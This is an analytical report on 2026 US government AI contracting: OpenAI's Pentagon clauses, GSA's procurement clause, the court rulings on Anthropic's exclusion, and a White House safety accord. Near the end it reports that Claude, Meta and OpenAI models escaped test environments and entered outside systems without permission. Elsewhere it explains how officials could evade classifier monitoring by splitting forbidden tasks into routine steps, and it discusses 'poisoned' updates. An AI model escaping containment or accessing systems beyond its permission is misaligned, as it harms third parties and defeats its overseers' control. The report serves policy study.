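The "all lawful purposes" baseline gives the Pentagon the most discretion. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines the clause phrase by phrase. It argues that "operational requirements" are whatever operations the Pentagon requires, and that "well-established" safety protocols for this technology don't exist yet. The Pentagon will probably write those protocols.

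The references to existing law still have some value. Tillipman, writing in Washington Technology, distinguishes what a restriction covers from who can enforce it. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights against unreasonable searches. But because its contract requires compliance with the Fourth Amendment, OpenAI could treat a violation as a breach, and it says it could then end the agreement. That right is more useful than a claim for damages, which would probably be small. However, OpenAI would first have to find out about the violation, and by then the surveillance would already have happened.

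The government can change some of the surveillance rules in the contract more easily than others. Only Congress can amend the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The president can rewrite Executive Order 12333, which sets the basic rules for American intelligence agencies, without Congress, and the secretary can rewrite the Pentagon directives.

The original contract also bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. A program could cover millions of people and still arguably be constrained if it had written procedures and a deadline for deleting data. Another clause bars use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law. That Act generally keeps the military out of civilian policing, but a president can lift much of the restriction by invoking the Insurrection Act,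 without a new secretary, a new statute or any change to the contract.

### Directive 3000.09

OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using its model to direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a July letter to Hegseth. The limit therefore depends mainly on the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09. The current version, from January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

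A person can exercise judgment over a weapon's use without controlling each shot. For example, a commander might decide that a weapon may attack any armoured vehicle in a certain valley for the next hour. Pentagon lawyers could conclude that this level of judgment is appropriate and that the directive doesn't require human control in this case. The contract would then allow OpenAI's model to choose the targets, even though the directive hadn't changed.

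Changing the directive is also fairly easy. The secretary or deputy secretary can sign a Pentagon directive without a vote in Congress or a public comment period. Officials normally circulate a draft among the department's offices first, which can take months, but a secretary could override the directive with a memo the same day. Howard and Versweyveld quote Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI as saying that the Pentagon can change its own policies "whenever it wants". Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to modify the directive and how the department decides what level of judgment is appropriate.

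### "As they exist today"

OpenAI anticipated this problem. In its announcement, it said the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to meet current standards even if those laws or policies later changed. A user on X asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or the law when the Pentagon used the model. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that the company had intended the law at signing.

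The published wording gives OpenAI little support. Howard and Versweyveld point out that lawyers who want a contract to follow the law as it stood on a certain date write a *freezing clause*, which is found mostly in international investment agreements. Nobody would need such clauses if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing. Mulligan's explanation doesn't solve this problem, because a court would look for what both parties agreed to and give little weight to an intention only one of them held.

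Their historical cases are less convincing. In 1871 a railroad settled an injury claim by giving a couple named Mottley free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the railroad no longer had to honour them. That law prohibited what the contract required, whereas OpenAI's problem is a future law or directive that permits more. The Pentagon could obey a more permissive law and still avoid the uses it had promised to avoid, so a clearly written freezing clause would probably be valid as an ordinary usage restriction, unless Congress required those uses. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that such a clause would bind the government at all, but *Winstar* suggests the government can at least owe damages.

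A contract could freeze each policy simply by citing it "as in effect on" a certain date, to use Tillipman's example. The published text comes closest where it cites Directive 3000.09 "(dtd 25 January 2023)", which she considers suggestive but not conclusive. The date appears only in the sentence about testing weapons to ensure they perform as intended, not in the sentence about human control. Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading of the date, a later secretary might have to keep the 2023 testing standard but could still let a weapon that passed its tests fire without a human decision.

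Another reason to doubt that the Pentagon agreed to a freeze is that it had just cancelled Anthropic's agreement because Anthropic insisted on limits on lawful uses. A freeze could impose the same kind of limit, for instance by stopping the Pentagon from using OpenAI's model for surveillance that a later law allowed.

### The March amendment

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. On 2 March OpenAI announced new contract language under which the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon accepted that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies.

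This is the strongest limit in the published text. It appears to forbid the Pentagon from using OpenAI's model on purchased data in the way Amodei had warned about, even where the law allows it. It also covers the deliberate tracking of one person, while OpenAI's original red line covered only mass surveillance.

However, the ban begins with the phrase "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman thinks the phrase could either reinforce the ban or make it conditional on what those laws require. Because the rest of the contract defines its limits by existing law, she expects the Pentagon, not OpenAI, to decide what the ban means.

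The word "intentionally" is a bigger weakness. Suppose the Pentagon buys location data from phones near its bases and uses the model to look for foreign spies. The model analyzes the movements of 50,000 Americans and flags 40 of them. Officials could argue that they intended to find spies and that the information about Americans was incidental. A new secretary who wanted more programs like this could have officials describe each one the same way, without amending the contract. Tillipman suggests defining "domestic surveillance" to include foreseeable results of this kind, or requiring special handling whenever they occur.

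She also criticizes the amendment for coming about through public backlash and a chief executive's posts on X, without formal legal review. The backlash produced a better contract, but OpenAI and the Pentagon added the new language in a weekend, so they could remove it as quickly, possibly without announcing it.

The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit is less exposed to a change of secretary than the others because lifting it requires OpenAI's consent. OpenAI described the limit in its announcement but did not include it in the contract language it quoted, so it is hard to know how binding the limit is. The limit also covers only certain agencies. The original contract has a clause on intelligence activities, which suggests that other parts of the Pentagon may use the model for them.

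The NSA may want access to OpenAI's models badly enough to ask for a new agreement. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) mentions reports that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the administration's attempt to ban the company. If the NSA did ask, OpenAI would have to decide whether refusing was worth a dispute like Anthropic's.

### Control by design

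OpenAI relies on technology as well as the contract to enforce its red lines. It argues that other labs reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It also says its own agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, with a "safety stack" that OpenAI runs. The stack includes *classifiers*, programs that check how people use a model and can flag or block forbidden requests. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The company says these arrangements let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its red lines.

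OpenAI is right that this addresses a serious weakness in Anthropic's arrangement, which relied on the contract alone. A contract lets a lab complain after a breach, but a classifier can block the request before the model answers.

In the test for whether a government keeps a condition, monitoring raises the chance of detection, p, and blocking reduces the government's gain, G. If a classifier stops a share b of forbidden uses, the government keeps the condition when

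(1 − b)G < p(C + R + L).

In the earlier example, the government broke the condition because its gain of 30 exceeded its expected loss of 17.5. Even an unreliable classifier can help. If it blocks half of the government's attempts, the gain falls to 15, which is less than the expected loss, so the government keeps the condition.

Classifiers have trouble with tasks that look harmless out of context. A request to match two lists of names might be part of a payroll check or a surveillance program, and an official could split a forbidden job into steps that each look routine. Cleared staff may notice what a classifier misses, but OpenAI hasn't said how many cleared staff it has or which records they can see.

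OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because this would require *edge deployment*, or running the model on the weapon itself. That argument works well for a drone that loses its radio link. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets for weapons with a reliable network connection, such as missile interceptors linked to a command centre. For those, OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the contract's weak clause about human control.

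### Why the safeguards depend on the Pentagon's tolerance

The published text permits all lawful purposes, while OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack. Tillipman asks which would prevail if the stack blocked a lawful use. The answer depends on language that OpenAI hasn't published. In his January memo, Hegseth called for models free of such constraints, so the Pentagon would probably claim that its right to lawful use prevails.

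Altman doesn't seem to expect OpenAI to win an argument like that. At a meeting soon after the deal, he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that having the best models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. The safeguards would then last only while replacing OpenAI was more trouble for the government than working with them.

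The Pentagon accepted an arrangement that, on paper, gives OpenAI more day-to-day control than Anthropic ever had. Under it, OpenAI runs its model in the cloud and can update its classifiers on its own, so it could also alter or cut off the model during a war more easily than Anthropic could, which was what Michael had feared. Tillipman suggests that the Pentagon preferred OpenAI's contract because its wording lets the government interpret the law. If that was the main reason, the Pentagon may become less tolerant of OpenAI's control the first time a classifier blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful and urgent.

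OpenAI could also change its mind and use its discretion over the safety stack to loosen it. A lab trying to keep a large customer might do this without telling the public. Outsiders can at least hold a company to a published contract clause.

OpenAI also gave political reasons for the agreement. It said AI labs should work closely with democratic governments and that it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, urged it to resolve the conflict with Anthropic, and opposed the supply chain risk designation. The Pentagon signed up more labs, but outsiders can't tell whether those labs got the same protections.

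### The other suppliers

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from seven companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. OpenAI, xAI and Google had already agreed to "any lawful use", according to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*. The Pentagon said the May agreements were for "lawful operational use".

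The Pentagon published almost nothing else about the terms. In July Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She asked whether their terms were identical and whether he had offered any company narrower terms that he had refused to offer Anthropic. She also asked whether OpenAI's contract still contained the language the company had agreed to in February, which she could not tell from public information.

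Michael said the Pentagon had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Having eight suppliers makes each one easier to replace, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly provide computing infrastructure, so not all of them can replace a leading lab's model. Reflection had not publicly released a model when it signed. The New York Times reported that officials hoped the agreements would also push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use".

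Michael also said the Pentagon was adding open-source suppliers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the Pentagon can run the model on its own computers, remove any filters and retrain it to refuse less. The developer can't monitor or block any of this. A lab that relies on control by design therefore competes both with companies that promise fewer limits and with developers that have no control over their models after release.

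### The clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed extending the "any lawful use" standard to civilian agencies. GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. Under the draft, an AI system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the vendor's policies. The clause would have overridden conflicting vendor terms, though a vendor could have tried to negotiate a different licence for a particular order.

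*GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the draft's ban on refusals wouldn't have required vendors to retrain their models, because it was directed at the instructions, filters and use restrictions that a company adds around a model. Civilian agencies could therefore have objected to the kind of safety stack that OpenAI runs for the Pentagon. The firm also saw a conflict between the ban and the draft's requirement that answers be truthful. AI companies often make a model refuse questions they know it can't answer reliably, so removing those refusals could produce more false answers.

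GSA had planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule in the spring, but delayed this and extended the comment period to 3 April. In *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), the advocacy group ARI expressed "grave concerns" about terms including the irrevocable licence. Companies objected too. On 17 June, GSA published a new draft that limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the change.

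After receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, GSA issued its final version in late September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause applies only when the government buys AI, not when a contractor uses AI internally. GSA also removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", which come from a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. They must also tell the government within seven days if a change materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. Neither Crowell & Moring's account of the June draft nor Will's account of the final clause mentions the ban on refusals, so GSA may have dropped it.

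The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. With a licence as narrow as the one in the June draft, an ordinary usage restriction might not conflict with the clause. A vendor could then keep a ban on tracking individuals, for example, as long as the agency hadn't bought the model for that purpose.

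GSA also gained some power between June and September. The June draft let it suspend use of a model until the vendor fixed performance problems, and now it can suspend use "at any time". It also reserved the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said people could understand that term very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thought the final clause offered fewer openings for political pressure than the earlier drafts, but warned that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). A new GSA head could therefore put pressure on a vendor without changing the clause.

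GSA and the Pentagon started from the same standard, but only GSA retreated from it. GSA published its drafts and took comments from many companies, while the Pentagon negotiated with one lab at a time and had just shown what could happen to a lab that refused. The Pentagon may also care more about unrestricted use, since it was settling a dispute over military operations, while GSA was writing general terms for office software as well as advanced models.

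The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a *class deviation*, a departure from GSA's usual purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts at their discretion. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), GSA planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule on 6 November, with formal rulemaking to follow in late November. Until GSA finishes that process, which will include another round of public comment, it can withdraw the clause with a memo.

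## The court rulings of August and September 2026

As agencies rewrote their contracts to allow "any lawful use", two federal courts ruled on what the Pentagon could do to a vendor that refused that term. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic. On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held 2–1 that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain. Neither court ordered the government to honour Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's lawsuits challenged its exclusion, and by then it had already lost both the contract and the limits in it.

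### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth excluded Anthropic on 3 March under two laws: Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress wrote for the Pentagon in 2010, and Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to sue twice because the two laws send challenges to different courts. A company can challenge a designation under the 2010 law in an ordinary federal court, but it can challenge one under the 2018 law only in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days.

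Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The laws differ in most other respects.

| | 2010 law (Section 3252) | 2018 law (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense | The head of a federal agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
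| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's use | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's use |
| Products | Technology for national security systems | Information technology more broadly |
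| Notice to the supplier | The law doesn't require it in advance | Required in advance, unless the need is urgent |

The word "adversary" doesn't easily describe an American company that argues openly about a contract. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older law described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The phrase "any person" describes such a company much more easily. The two courts could therefore have reached opposite results while both reading their own statute correctly. But they also disagreed about the Constitution, which is the same in both cases.

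### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin reviewed three actions: Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude, Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic, and the formal designation under the 2010 law. She found the important facts undisputed and decided the case without a trial.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been arguing in public about how far a government should go in using AI. As evidence of motive, she relied largely on the officials' words. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited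 its public statements as a reason to distrust it.

The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin found that it hadn't proved this. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, and nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. She also noted that the government's lawyers had said the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model no matter what rights its contract gave it. She reasoned that, if this was true, Anthropic couldn't have avoided the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

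This is the most debatable part of the ruling. Hegseth had threatened the designation as a penalty for refusing "all lawful uses" before Amodei refused in public, and Michael kept trying to close a deal even after the designation. Accepting the term would therefore probably have solved most of the problem. There is strong evidence that speech made the punishment harsher and more public, but it is less clear that speech, rather than the refusal itself, caused the exclusion.

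Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin thought this leniency didn't apply, because Hegseth had told companies to cut ties with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military, and a customer has no such power. She added that the government would lose under the lenient test too. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer was reluctant to say yes or no.

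Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by damaging the company's reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first letting it respond. She compared this to a 1971 Supreme Court case about officials who posted the names of "excessive" drinkers and banned shops from selling them alcohol.

A chance to respond might have mattered, because Michael was mistaken in his main fear, that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. He repeated the claim in a court declaration on 17 March, but in his next declaration, a week later, he dropped it and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the government no longer disputed that Anthropic couldn't access a model after it was deployed.

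Lin held that the 2010 law covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code. She wrote that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The Pentagon had also skipped steps that might have slowed the decision. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while negotiating with the company. The six identical letters Hegseth sent to congressional committees didn't discuss the less intrusive measures he was supposed to have considered.

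She also found the designation arbitrary because the official reasons didn't hold up. Michael wrote his risk memo on the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government kept talking to Anthropic about using its Mythos model, which made little sense if it believed the company might sabotage its software. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

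Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's order. She also granted a permanent injunction, reasoning that without one, agencies could resume carrying out Trump's order. She left the details to a separate order and refused to delay the injunction by a week. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and it lost against several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban.

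Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The government may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, for any reason that isn't retaliation. Lawfare, a legal publication, likewise wrote of the case that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to "break up with a vendor".

Thayer, who supported the government, agreed that invoking "national security" can't end a court's review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

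### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. A refusal of this kind is weak evidence about the merits, and one of the three judges later voted for Anthropic.

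At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao wondered whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted.

Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including 149 former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only brief supporting the government. No rival lab filed in its own name, though several technology trade associations did.

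Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Rao joined it. The central question was what "manipulate" means in the 2018 law. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, so the word should cover only acts with ill intent. Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the specific terms before it, and the earlier terms in this list include sabotage and malicious functions.

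The majority gave the word a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" as declining to grant or allow something. On this reading, a supplier can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

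The text gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, so it evidently knew how to require a bad motive when it wanted to. A commander who needs a system to work also faces the same problem whether the vendor blocked it out of malice or principle.

Once the majority had set aside the question of motive, it needed only evidence that Claude might not do what the Pentagon wanted. It noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and that there had been a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

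Lin had looked at some of the same history, including the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the executive's question about the military operation, and thought it showed very little. The majority also relied on what Anthropic builds into its models, although the military's limits on surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract. Lin's facts show that Anthropic was not a saboteur, but they don't rule out the majority's concern that Claude might not always do as the Pentagon asked.

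The risk from future models had become the government's main technical argument. The Pentagon has to keep replacing its copies of Claude to stay current, and each new version gives Anthropic another chance to change the model's behavior. Government lawyers told Lin that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. She answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, so nothing justified acting before Anthropic could respond. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the Pentagon's view that "continued integration" of Claude was a risk. The need for new versions makes that view more plausible, but the same risk applies to every lab's models.

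The majority also rejected the speech claim. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company its decision and reasons and given it a fair chance to contest them. The 2018 law lets an agency act first and give notice later in urgent cases.

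Anthropic (2026) states in its brief that it received a notice on 4 March but didn't get the formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August, which held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Whether Anthropic's case was different depends largely on whether there was a real emergency in March. An emergency is hard to believe, because Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

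### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented entirely on the meaning of the statute. She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the law's history in Congress, and concluded that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who carry out "intentionally subversive acts" by deceptive means. On her reading, the law doesn't cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions in its contract.

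Her main objection was that, under the majority's definition, a contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable would be "not only a risk but a certainty", because it would have told the Pentagon exactly how it intended to limit the product.

The majority's definition could cover ordinary software licensing. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a mapping program for 500 users, and the program blocks the 501st. The company has controlled how its product works and declined to allow a use, so it seems to meet the definition, even though it only wants payment for the extra user. An official would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. Those two findings would be the main protection for a vendor with an inconvenient licence, and judges tend to defer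 to the Pentagon on both.

Henderson's reading also has a drawback. If the law covers only deceptive acts, the Pentagon can't use it against a supplier that openly announces it will cut off a weapon system in a war. The Pentagon would have to rely on ordinary purchasing powers, which are slower, especially when the supplier's product is built into another company's.

### What each ruling left in place

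The rulings are compatible because they cover different uses of Claude. Lin's injunction let civilian agencies keep buying Claude and let defense contractors keep using it for work that doesn't involve the Pentagon's systems. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Claude from those systems and from contractors' work on them.

The Justice Department had already narrowed the designation under the 2010 law while defending it. According to Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for commercial and other federal work, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system. The lawyers said the Pentagon might decide to forbid that use as well, but by some means other than the designation.

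This concession weakens the best practical argument for exclusion, that integrators could bring a restricted model back into military systems after the Pentagon had dropped it. The Pentagon can write a ban on Claude into each contract, which is slower than one order covering every supplier but does much less damage to the lab's other business.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary and others "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's ruling and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions.

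By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few for a confident forecast, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee a win for Anthropic. The government's appeal against Lin's March preliminary injunction had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

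### How exclusion changes later bargaining

A seller that won't accept a customer's terms expects to lose the sale and can look for another buyer. An excluded lab also loses many of those other buyers, including the rest of the Pentagon and every company that would have used the lab's model in something it sells to the Pentagon.

In the earlier test of whether a lab gives in to a threat, K is what it would lose by dropping its condition, and q is the chance that the government acts. The loss it faces can be split in two. Let v be the value of the contract, m the value of the rest of the market that the government would close, and s the chance that courts let the closure stand. Leaving aside what the lab loses while it waits for a ruling, it keeps its condition when

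K > q(v + sm).

Suppose a lab values its condition at $500 million, the contract is worth $200 million, the rest of the market is worth $1.8 billion, and the chance that the government acts is 50 percent. If courts would uphold the exclusion only 20 percent of the time, the expected loss is $280 million and the lab holds firm. If they would uphold it 80 percent of the time, the expected loss is $820 million and the lab gives in. The lab switches when the chance of the exclusion being upheld passes about 44 percent. A lab could therefore have sensibly changed its answer between August and October, even if it cared just as much about its condition.

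The D.C. Circuit's ruling probably matters more for s than Lin's, because an official can choose which law to use. No other court can review an exclusion under the 2018 law, so the majority's reading applies to every such case unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. The 2018 law is also available outside the Pentagon, so the head of a civilian agency who dislikes a lab's usage restrictions could try to use it.

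A careful official could also avoid many of the problems in the case before Lin by staying off social media, having the right person assess the risk, explaining why milder measures wouldn't work, and giving the company time to reply. Lin's reading of "adversary" would still stand, but it protects a vendor only when the official uses the 2010 law.

The threat of exclusion can also lead a lab to agree to delete a restriction. The government then commits no breach and owes no compensation, so C is zero in the test for when a government keeps a condition. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits in 2025, then treated the company's insistence on them as part of a security risk in 2026. A lab can no longer assume that it is safe to enforce a condition because the government once agreed to it.

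The ruling creates a particular problem for technical safeguards like OpenAI's. A classifier that blocks a lawful military use directly controls the product and denies that use. On the majority's reading, OpenAI's safety stack would be easier to label a supply chain risk than Anthropic's limit, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's safety stack, but a later secretary might object to it.

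Other companies also have reason to be cautious. In the four weeks before Lin's first injunction, an Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that had nothing to do with defense. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and of members who didn't know what to do about products that Claude had helped to build. An integrator gains little from a lab's principles and may have to rebuild its product because of them, so it will probably prefer a lab that sets no conditions.

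How much of this has already affected negotiations is hard to tell. Eight suppliers had accepted "lawful operational use" by May, before either ruling, and some might have done so without any threat. Nobody has yet seen what full exclusion does to a large lab. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures by then. Anthropic also has a large private business to fall back on. For a smaller lab that sells mainly to the government, m would be nearly the whole company, and the lab would probably drop the condition without being threatened.

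## The White House safety accord, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on AI safety. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed four days after the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain. Twenty months earlier, on his first day back in office, Trump had revoked Joe Biden's AI order, which required companies to report safety tests to the government. The accord asks companies to check their own models, hire outside auditors and report to their own boards, but it doesn't restore the duty to report to the government.

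### How the administration returned to AI safety

Trump's officials had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but continued its testing. According to therustproof's blog post *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026), the center reached agreements in May 2026 to examine new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Labs agree to this testing voluntarily, so the post's description of the center as a "federal gatekeeper" is too strong.

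At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order that put early testing on a more formal basis. Labs could offer national security agencies a 30-day look at their most capable hacking models. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) notes that the government got no authority to approve or block a launch. OpenAI published a proposal for a full federal framework the next day (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026), so at least one lab was asking for more than the order offered.

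By early October, the Commerce Department had run these voluntary reviews on top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). One department was therefore studying Anthropic's models while another was defending its exclusion of the company in court. Anthropic's Mythos model helps explain this split. Safety experts feared that it could attack critical infrastructure on its own, and the government kept talking to Anthropic about using it even after calling the company a supply chain risk. A government that fears such a model or wants to use it needs the lab's cooperation, which it can't get by winning a lawsuit.

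Anthropic then reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their models had also escaped their test environments. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports these figures and notes that the midterm elections were five weeks away.

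The accord was therefore a policy reversal under the same president, this time towards more safety work. But his administration's view of regulation hadn't changed. On the day of the signing, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### What the companies signed

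The White House calls the document the Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it has one page of text and one of signatures. Trump signed it with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. All of these companies except xAI had signed Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

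The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It must also ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" separately assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole process and receives reports from everyone involved.

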